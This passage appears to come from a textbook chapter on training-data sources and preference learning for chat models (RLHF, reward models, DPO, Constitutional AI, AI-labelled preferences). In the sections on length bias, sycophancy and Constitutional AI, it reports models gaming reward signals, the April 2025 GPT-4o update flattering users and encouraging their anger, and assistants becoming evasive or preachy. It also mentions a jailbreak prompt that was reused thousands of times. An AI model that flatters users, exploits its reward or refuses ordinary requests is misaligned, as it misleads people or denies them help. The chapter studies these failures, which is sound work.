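Contributors earned points, with extra points when others ranked their replies highly. Moderators used a "Trollboard" to find people whose messages attracted complaints. Under the guidelines, contributors were to write polite, concise and friendly answers, warn about dangers, and refuse only requests that were illegal or highly inappropriate.

The project collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages, but most of its 66,497 trees were single prompts not yet drawn in the lottery. Only 10,968 trees were complete. A small number of very active users wrote a large share of the data. In a survey of 270 contributors recruited through the project's chat server, 89.1% identified as male. Well-known members of the Spanish machine-learning community publicized the project, and Spanish became the second most common language in the data.

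A 40-billion-parameter model trained only on the volunteers' best-ranked OpenAssistant conversations got a chat rating of 1192, above ChatGPT's 1110. But on HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 0.09 against ChatGPT's 0.72. Kilcher and colleagues also tried RLHF and got less consistent gains than OpenAI. They suspected this was because their volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while OpenAI's contractors had ranked replies written by the model being trained.

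### Logs of real conversations

Volunteers and employees who write prompts for a dataset have to imagine what a user would want. Researchers can avoid this by offering a free chatbot and recording what people type, but the replies in those logs come from a model.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the replies | Average prompt and reply, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | 110 and 91 |
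| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Almost entirely volunteers | 33 and 212 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors trying out chatbots | 25 models | 70 and 216 |
| WildChat | Visitors to two free chatbots | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 296 and 441 |

The lengths come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put two chatbots on Hugging Face's website, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account but had to agree twice to the collection and release of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. They used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details. The tools missed some, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes a further clean-up after other researchers alerted the WildChat team.

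In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, 61.9% of opening prompts asked for creative writing or help with writing, and 6.3% asked for facts. The categories differ from OpenAI's, but writing tasks were the most common in both. However, WildChat's users weren't typical of ChatGPT's. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that a free service without a login may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT was banned, and people who wanted explicit or prohibited content.

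At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of users' messages as containing such content, and both flagged 3.7%. Just 211 users sent one prompt for getting round the chatbots' restrictions a total of 3,903 times, and it produced a flagged reply 62% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning treats every such reply as a demonstration of how to comply, so developers who use the logs need to decide which replies to train on.

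Even so, Zhao and colleagues got good results by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an early, uncurated part of WildChat. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model scored 6.35 out of 10 on a set of chat questions, slightly above Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 (6.26) and Vicuna (6.13), an open chatbot trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. It scored well below GPT-3.5 (7.94), which had written most of the replies in the logs.

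For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected a million conversations from a public demonstration of Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. The requests are real in that people chose to type them, but many visitors came to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions and finds that hostile and explicit prompts cluster near the beginning. Training data drawn from these conversations may therefore contain more trick questions and fewer ordinary tasks than an assistant would receive in everyday use.

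WildChat's largest public release runs to July 2025 and includes replies from GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. It leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) uses this release to study how long people keep chatting.

### Training on users' own chats

The companies that run popular assistants have far larger logs than these. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it made the service free partly to collect feedback, and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for reports of problems. OpenAI's policy in 2025 let it train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turned this off, but it did not train on business customers' data by default.

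Anthropic had generally kept consumer conversations out of training unless users agreed or sent feedback. In August 2025, it announced that people on its free and paid personal plans would have to choose whether to allow training on their new and resumed chats. It would keep their data for up to five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they refused. The change did not apply to its business services.

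## Human comparisons and the reward models trained on them

Judging which of two finished answers is better takes less time and skill than writing a demonstration, and people can often do it for tasks they couldn't carry out themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using human judgments of which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. Few people could have demonstrated one by steering the robot's joints.

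Developers could instead ask judges for a mark out of ten, but two judges who think equally well of a response may give it different marks. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also had trouble getting consistent scores when they asked people to rate text.

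Comparisons also show a model what to avoid. Askell and colleagues tested when this helps by training some models to imitate good answers and others to tell good answers from bad ones. On tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as summarizing, the models trained on comparisons were much better at picking the better answer. On tasks where answers are either right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests, the two methods did about equally well.

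### From comparisons to scores

A *reward model* is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, $r$. Training assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, and chess ratings use the same idea:

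$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the judge preferred and $y_l$ the one the judge rejected. The loss for one comparison is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's probability for the judge's choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and training would change the parameters more. Adding ten points to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

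InstructGPT's developers had contractors rank four to nine answers at once to get more comparisons from each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 ranking prompts would have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs if no contractor ranked two answers as equal.

The 36 pairs made from nine answers to the same prompt are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, each answer could appear in up to eight training steps, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by putting all of a prompt's pairs into one batch and averaging the losses. This also reduced computation, because the model had to score each answer only once.

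### Reinforcement learning on the scores

In the next step, the chat model writes answers to prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more likely, a little at a time. For InstructGPT, the quantity to maximize was

$$E\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \Big] + \gamma\, E\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

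where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer from the model in training, $\pi$ gives that model's probabilities, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ gives those of a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, and $z$ is a piece of pretraining text.

The term with $\beta$ reduces the reward for answers that are much more likely under the model being trained than under the frozen copy. If an answer is ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the reward falls by 0.23. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, so researchers call the term the *KL penalty*.

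The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people judged. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained summarizers against the same reward model with penalties of different strengths. People liked the summaries better after a little optimization. As optimization increased further, the predicted scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually the summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

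The last term continues ordinary next-token training on pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including SQuAD and translation from French. The extra training greatly reduced these drops, and contractors liked the answers just as much.

### DPO: comparisons without a reward model

This procedure needs several large models in memory at once, and the chat model has to keep writing new answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the chat model on the comparisons directly. They started from the fact that, for any reward $r$, the ideal solution to the problem with a KL penalty (leaving out the pretraining term) has a known form:

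$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model takes each answer's probability under the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so in practice it is far too expensive to calculate. Solving for the reward gives

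$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which therefore cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the loss for *direct preference optimization* (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

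Here $\pi_\theta$ is the chat model being trained. The term $\Delta_w$ is the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, and $\Delta_l$ is the same change for the rejected answer.

The score is now computed from the chat model's own probabilities. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a score difference of 0.8 means that training has multiplied the preferred answer's probability, relative to the rejected one's, by about 3,000. Over an answer of 100 tokens, that is an average increase of about 8% per token.

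DPO keeps the comparisons, the frozen starting model and $\beta$, but removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning and the need to generate new answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making training simpler and more stable. DPO also made old comparisons easier to reuse. Rafailov and colleagues collected none of their own for training and instead used OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's conversations, both described below. DPO works best if the starting model would plausibly have written the answers in the data. Rafailov and colleagues didn't have the model that wrote Anthropic's replies, so they first fine-tuned another model to imitate the preferred ones.

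On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written summary 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. The conversation test provides weaker evidence about PPO, because the ready-made PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tried did no better than a base model with 2.8 billion parameters. All the models tested had 6 billion parameters or fewer.

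### Clips, stories and summaries

In the 2017 project, contractors compared clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. Results on Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The backflip took 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers could supply in under an hour.

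Christiano and colleagues also found that people have to keep comparing new clips as the model's behaviour changes during training. When a model learned to play the table-tennis game Pong only from comparisons made at the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips had never shown this behaviour, so the judges had no chance to rate it poorly.

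Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, using GPT-2. Workers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four texts. With 5,000 such choices for each style, GPT-2 learned to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive way. People preferred the cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and the descriptive ones 86% of the time.

Summaries went less well, even with 60,000 choices. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, skipping irrelevant openings. Workers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, though not to the article's first three sentences. The instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and some seem to have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, which taught the model to copy.

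Stiennon and colleagues responded by managing the judges more closely. They gave contractors detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room and monitored how often the contractors agreed with the researchers. Contractors and researchers agreed 77% of the time, compared with 73% for two researchers. The contractors compared summaries of posts from Reddit, where writers often add their own summary under the label "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). People preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the original writers' summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate those summaries, the figure was 43%. The models also summarized news articles well, although the training data contained only Reddit posts.

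### Answers with sources, and votes on forums

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) addressed the problem that judges can't easily tell whether a long factual answer is true. They gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and had it quote passages from the pages it visited, so that judges could check an answer against its references. About 6,000 demonstrations taught the model to search, follow links and quote. Contractors then compared pairs of its answers, nearly all to questions from ELI5.

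The best version wrote 64 answers and used the one that the reward model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A model that only imitates its demonstrators would not be expected to pass 50%, so the comparisons probably improved the answers. Judges also preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit reply 69% of the time, after the researchers had removed the citations. Picking the best of 64 answers helped more than reinforcement learning did. It won 68% of comparisons against the model trained only on demonstrations, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning.

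Forums also hold millions of judgements that nobody had to pay for. Askell and colleagues used them to train reward models before the expensive human comparisons, a stage they called *preference model pre-training*. For Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they scored each answer with

$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\big) + 1 \text{ if the questioner accepted it}$$

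and set the score to −1 if the votes were negative on balance. An accepted answer with seven upvotes scores 4. Answers with six and seven upvotes both score 3 if neither was accepted, so they can't form a pair. This gave 5.8 million training pairs. Reddit votes supplied another 1.1 million, and Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million by pairing vandalized passages with the versions that editors restored. The researchers left out Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum because one of their tests drew on it.

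The extra pretraining stage helped large reward models most when they were then trained on only a few hundred or a few thousand human comparisons. It worked better when the pretraining data labeled one answer good and the other bad than when it gave a full ranking. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained on one forum's detailed ranking has to unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently.

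The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), from 2022, made the same kind of data widely available. It has 385,563 items from 18 areas of Reddit, such as legal advice and anthropology, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Earlier comments on Reddit have longer to collect votes, so SHP includes a pair only if the comment with more votes is also the newer one. People wrote both comments in each pair, so a model trained on SHP learns which human answers readers liked. In most other comparison datasets, people judge the output of a model.

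### HH-RLHF: helpful and harmful conversations

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected comparisons during live conversations with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models. After each message, the crowdworker saw two replies, chose one and continued the conversation from it. Workers collecting helpfulness data asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Workers collecting harmlessness data tried to provoke the model and chose the more *harmful* reply. The reward model learned to score the other reply higher.

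The dataset, HH-RLHF, grew in three stages:

| Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The model distilled from 14 invented conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

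The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because a refusal is usually safe but rarely helpful. Training on both kinds fixed most of this. Bai and colleagues still regretted having workers choose the more harmful reply, because the conversations got worse as they went on. The resulting data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but contained less about how to respond well to a hostile user.

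Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues doubted this would hold for real-world tasks. In Anthropic's next project, Constitutional AI, people still judged helpfulness, but a model judged harmlessness.

### Sparrow: one rule at a time

Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide for themselves what counted as harmful. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, instead wrote 23 short rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. A participant saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it and reported whether it had. Other judges chose the best of several replies, some of which included evidence from a Google search. The two kinds of judgement were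 used to train separate reward models, and reinforcement learning used both. Sparrow's practice questions, like WebGPT's, included questions from ELI5.

Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, judges found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. Training on preferences alone made people like Sparrow's replies more but also made it break more rules. From the separate judgements, Glaese and colleagues could also see on which rules Sparrow had not improved, including those on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. They had collected less data on these to protect participants' well-being. They also suspected that judges who had never worked with the rules sometimes chose replies that broke them.

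### Llama 2: over a million comparisons

The largest set from this period that a developer described in detail came from Meta. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report 1,418,091 comparisons from paid annotators, collected in weekly batches as the chat model improved. An annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two replies and said how much better the chosen one was. The loss could take this into account:

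$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

The margin $m$ was large when the annotator found one reply significantly better and small when there was hardly any difference, so the reward model had to score the two replies further apart when the preference was clear. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

Meta didn't release these comparisons. It trained its reward models on them together with about 1.5 million open comparisons, including HH-RLHF, the summary and WebGPT comparisons, SHP and over a million pairs from Stack Exchange. In tests on about 4,000 prompts, people preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and judged the two equal 31.5% of the time. Few other developers could afford so many human judgements, which is one reason datasets such as UltraFeedback use a model's judgements instead.

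| Dataset | Judges | What they judged | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary comparisons (TL;DR) | Contractors | Two summaries of a Reddit post | 64,832 |
| WebGPT | Contractors | Two answers with references | About 21,500 |
| Stack Exchange pairs | Visitors, by voting | Two human answers | 5.8 million |
| SHP | Reddit users, by voting | Two human comments | 385,563 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk | Two replies in a conversation | About 162,000 |
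| Llama 2 | Annotators working for Meta | Two replies in a conversation | 1,418,091 |

Researchers still use the older sets. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains on 70,781 comparisons from HH-RLHF, and *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses small samples of HH-RLHF and SHP. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) tests its method on the Reddit summaries. It identifies poor summaries with an OpenAssistant reward model trained partly on OpenAI's summary comparisons. The same reward model is also one of the experiment's two judges, so its scores may reflect the preferences it was trained on more than better summaries.

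### Longer answers win

People often prefer the longer of two answers, sometimes with good reason, and reward models exaggerate this preference. Stiennon and colleagues had contractors improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of their 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over the same model without human feedback. After correcting for length, people still preferred its summaries to the Reddit writers' about 65% of the time.

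In other experiments, length explains much more. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a reward based only on the answer's length. This reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had made over supervised fine-tuning in their tests.

Model judges have the same bias. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Prompting it to consider conciseness as well brought its choices closer to people's.

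The remedies mostly try to measure length separately. Sparrow's reward included a simple bonus for concise replies. In Nvidia's HelpSteer (2023), annotators rated about 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer can then reward the first few and penalize verbosity, which is impossible when the data only records which answer was better. HelpSteer2 (2024) had at least three people rate each answer. Most of its prompts came from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, but the answers were new.

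Chatbot Arena, whose visitors compare two anonymous models, corrects for style when it calculates its rankings. Since 2024 it has been able to estimate the probability that model A beats model B as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \gamma d)$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' strengths, $d$ measures how much longer and more heavily formatted A's answer is, and $\gamma$ is how much that sways the voters. Some small models that write long, neatly formatted answers dropped in the rankings after this correction. The correction applies to the ranking, however, and the votes stay the same. A developer who trains on the raw votes still trains on the voters' taste for long answers and bullet points.

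### Who does the judging

Two judges often disagree about the same pair. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and judges decided independently, about 16% of labels would go against the majority. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

A reward model can also learn the habits of particular people. When Bai and colleagues first reviewed their data, they found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of it. They then chose which workers to keep based on how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, without checking how well the workers judged responses. All their workers on Mechanical Turk were in the United States.

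Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of people they weren't trained on. They divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The gap is small, but the group left out had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the experiment didn't measure how well the scores would suit people outside the team. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

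Chatbot Arena has far more judges. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. But these people choose to visit a site for comparing AI models, and the site has little information about them. Its rankings can also be a poor guide to a model's quality if a developer optimizes for them. In April 2025, Meta entered a chatty experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which took second place. The version Meta released ranked far lower.

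*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, records who judged the models' replies. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, some about values or controversial subjects, and scored the replies on a sliding scale. Each score is linked to a specific but anonymous participant, so researchers can compare rankings from different groups of participants, and the rankings do differ. PRISM still has gaps, since the conversations are in English and most participants lived in Western countries.

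### Agreeing with the user

People who can't check an answer have to judge it by how it looks. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers often chose replies with broken web addresses, which they could have discovered with one click. The reward model learned a similar preference. In one test, it scored a fluent explanation of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors much higher than a reply admitting ignorance of how the elections work.

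*Sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, has a similar cause. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred in HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, even after allowing for other features such as truthfulness. They also showed people and reward models a correct answer next to a well-written one that confirmed the user's mistake. Both usually preferred the correct answer, but sometimes chose the other. A reward model trained on such data tends to reward agreement, so reinforcement learning makes the chat model more likely to agree with users.

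OpenAI ran into this problem on a large scale in April 2025. On the 25th it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised terrible ideas and encouraged people's anger or doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on the 28th.

OpenAI explained the update's sycophancy in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company combines several reward signals in training, and the update had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change in the update had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that thumbs-up ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

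The usual checks before release had not stopped the update. It scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured the same kind of user approval that the update had rewarded.

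OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when other metrics look good, and to give more weight to what its testers notice. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of prompts written to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o.

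## Preference labels produced by AI models

Developers who can't afford as many human comparisons as Meta collected for Llama 2 can have a language model pick the better of two answers instead. The rest of training can stay the same, since a reward model or DPO needs only a prompt, two answers and a label.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe a simple way to get the label. The judge model receives some instructions, the prompt and both answers, numbered 1 and 2. The software reads the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as its next token, and rescales them to add up to 1. A result of 0.6 and 0.4 records a weak preference for the first answer, which a plain choice between the two can't do. If $p$ is the first answer's share and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward model's scores, the loss becomes

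$$L = -p \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - (1-p) \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

With $p$ at 0.6, the loss is lowest when the first answer scores 0.41 higher than the second. With $p$ at 1, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's HH-RLHF workers had often rewarded evasive replies, and the assistant trained on their labels refused to answer many controversial questions. Changing this with human feedback would have required new labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) instead wrote a short list of principles describing what they wanted, which they called a constitution, and had models apply them.

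The first stage makes data for supervised fine-tuning. It starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which readily assists with bad requests. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The software then asks the model to point out anything harmful in the reply, and the model writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. When asked to rewrite the reply, the model advises against the idea and mentions possible legal trouble. The software repeats both steps until it has four revisions, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on all the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

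The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models revised almost as well without them.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. A judge model receives the conversation, both replies and a principle, again one of 16, and chooses between the replies. One principle is to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

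| Input | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harmful replies | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Prompts asking for help | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 182,831 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | None | 965,442 |

People also wrote the principles and some worked examples of critiques, revisions and judgements. But the principles are so short that, as with Anthropic's 14 invented conversations, the model must learn most of the standard it applies from its pretraining text.

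Crowdworkers rated the final model as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, with little loss of helpfulness. The final model was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the crowdworkers in this test had instructions to prefer replies that engaged with the question when both were equally harmless, and the people who labelled the older data did not. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the better criteria rather than from using a model instead of people to label harmlessness.

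With too much training, the model became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues reduced this by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and by softening the labels. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it nearly always gave its choice a probability close to 100%, and the trained model's replies became more extreme. Limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked best.

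### The same answers with different judges

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly. Using OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 for the same pairs of answers. They then used each reward model to train a smaller PaLM 2 and had people rank the outputs.

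| What people compared | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against supervised fine-tuning | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against supervised fine-tuning | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

The figures show how often people preferred the first model named in each row. The differences between AI and human labels are within the margin of error. For harmlessness, people rated each reply on its own and judged 88% harmless after training with AI labels, 76% with human labels and 64% with neither.

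Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Using both kinds together brought no improvement over human labels alone. The model judging the replies didn't need to be stronger than the one being trained. In one experiment on helpfulness, the starting model scored its own replies during reinforcement learning, and people preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time.

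These results show that a model can replace the crowdworkers who labelled these particular datasets. For HH-RLHF, the crowdworkers are a modest standard, because Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with them.

### UltraFeedback: old prompts, new answers, new labels

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used AI feedback to build a large open dataset for general chat. They didn't write any prompts. They took 63,967 from six existing datasets:

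| Source | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 20,000 prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared |
| Evol-Instruct and UltraChat | 10,000 each, both model-written |
| FLAN | 3,000 reasoning tasks, and ten examples of every task in its other parts |
| TruthfulQA and FalseQA | Questions that invite false answers or contain false assumptions |

UltraFeedback includes items that FLAN took from benchmarks much older than chat models. The benchmarks' short answers served as a reference for scoring honesty, but models wrote all the replies that GPT-4 scored. For each prompt, the software picked four models at random from a pool of 17, including GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 2 and the much weaker Alpaca, and had each write an answer. It also gave each model a randomly chosen principle, such as honesty or helpfulness, to make the answers more varied.

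Cui and colleagues deliberately included models of different sizes from the same family. If every answer in one style came from a strong model, a reward model could learn to recognise the style and ignore the quality. When strong and weak models write alike, style is a less reliable sign of which answer is better.

GPT-4 then rated all four answers together, giving each a score from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written description of each score and gave reasons for its ratings. In a separate step, it wrote a critique of each answer. The resulting dataset has about 256,000 answers and over a million pieces of feedback.

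Three students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so random guessing would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with each of them 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more than they agreed with one another. It did worse on mathematics, code and logic. When an expert worked out the correct answers to those questions, the results closely matched the students' judgements and differed from GPT-4's.

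In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned the scores into DPO pairs. They averaged the four scores for each answer, took the answer with the highest average as "chosen" and picked one of the other three at random as "rejected". They picked at random, instead of always using the worst answer, to get more varied pairs with answers that were harder to tell apart. The pairs leave out the size of the difference between the averages, the scores for separate qualities and GPT-4's written reasons.

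They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on conversations from UltraChat, then ran DPO on the pairs. Each training run took a few hours on 16 graphics processors. The resulting model, Zephyr, scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, against 6.86 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. It was much worse than the leading closed models at mathematics and code. GPT-4 was also the judge in MT-Bench, so the test rewarded the same preferences as the training data. Zephyr's score on TruthfulQA is also hard to interpret, because UltraFeedback included prompts from that benchmark.

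*Olmo 3* lists 32,778 UltraFeedback prompts among the 200,000 used for preference training of the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think. Ai2 reused only the prompts, some of which UltraFeedback had itself taken from earlier datasets. It replaced the answers and didn't use GPT-4's scores.

### Delta learning: pairs without a judge

Ai2 labelled the new pairs by a much simpler rule, always preferring the stronger model's answer. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had shown in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this can work even when the stronger model is no better than the model being trained, because a model can learn from the difference between two answers when neither is worth imitating.

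An experiment with headings demonstrated this. A small Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs where an answer with three headings beat one with two, it used 81.1, and nearly every word was a heading. The model learns from such pairs that more headings are better, but not how many are enough.

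Geng and colleagues then replaced the preference data for Tülu 3, in which GPT-4o had judged answers from strong models. They kept the 271,000 prompts but paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original data raised it to 63.0. This saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o judgements, or under four cents per prompt. When GPT-4o judged the new pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time.

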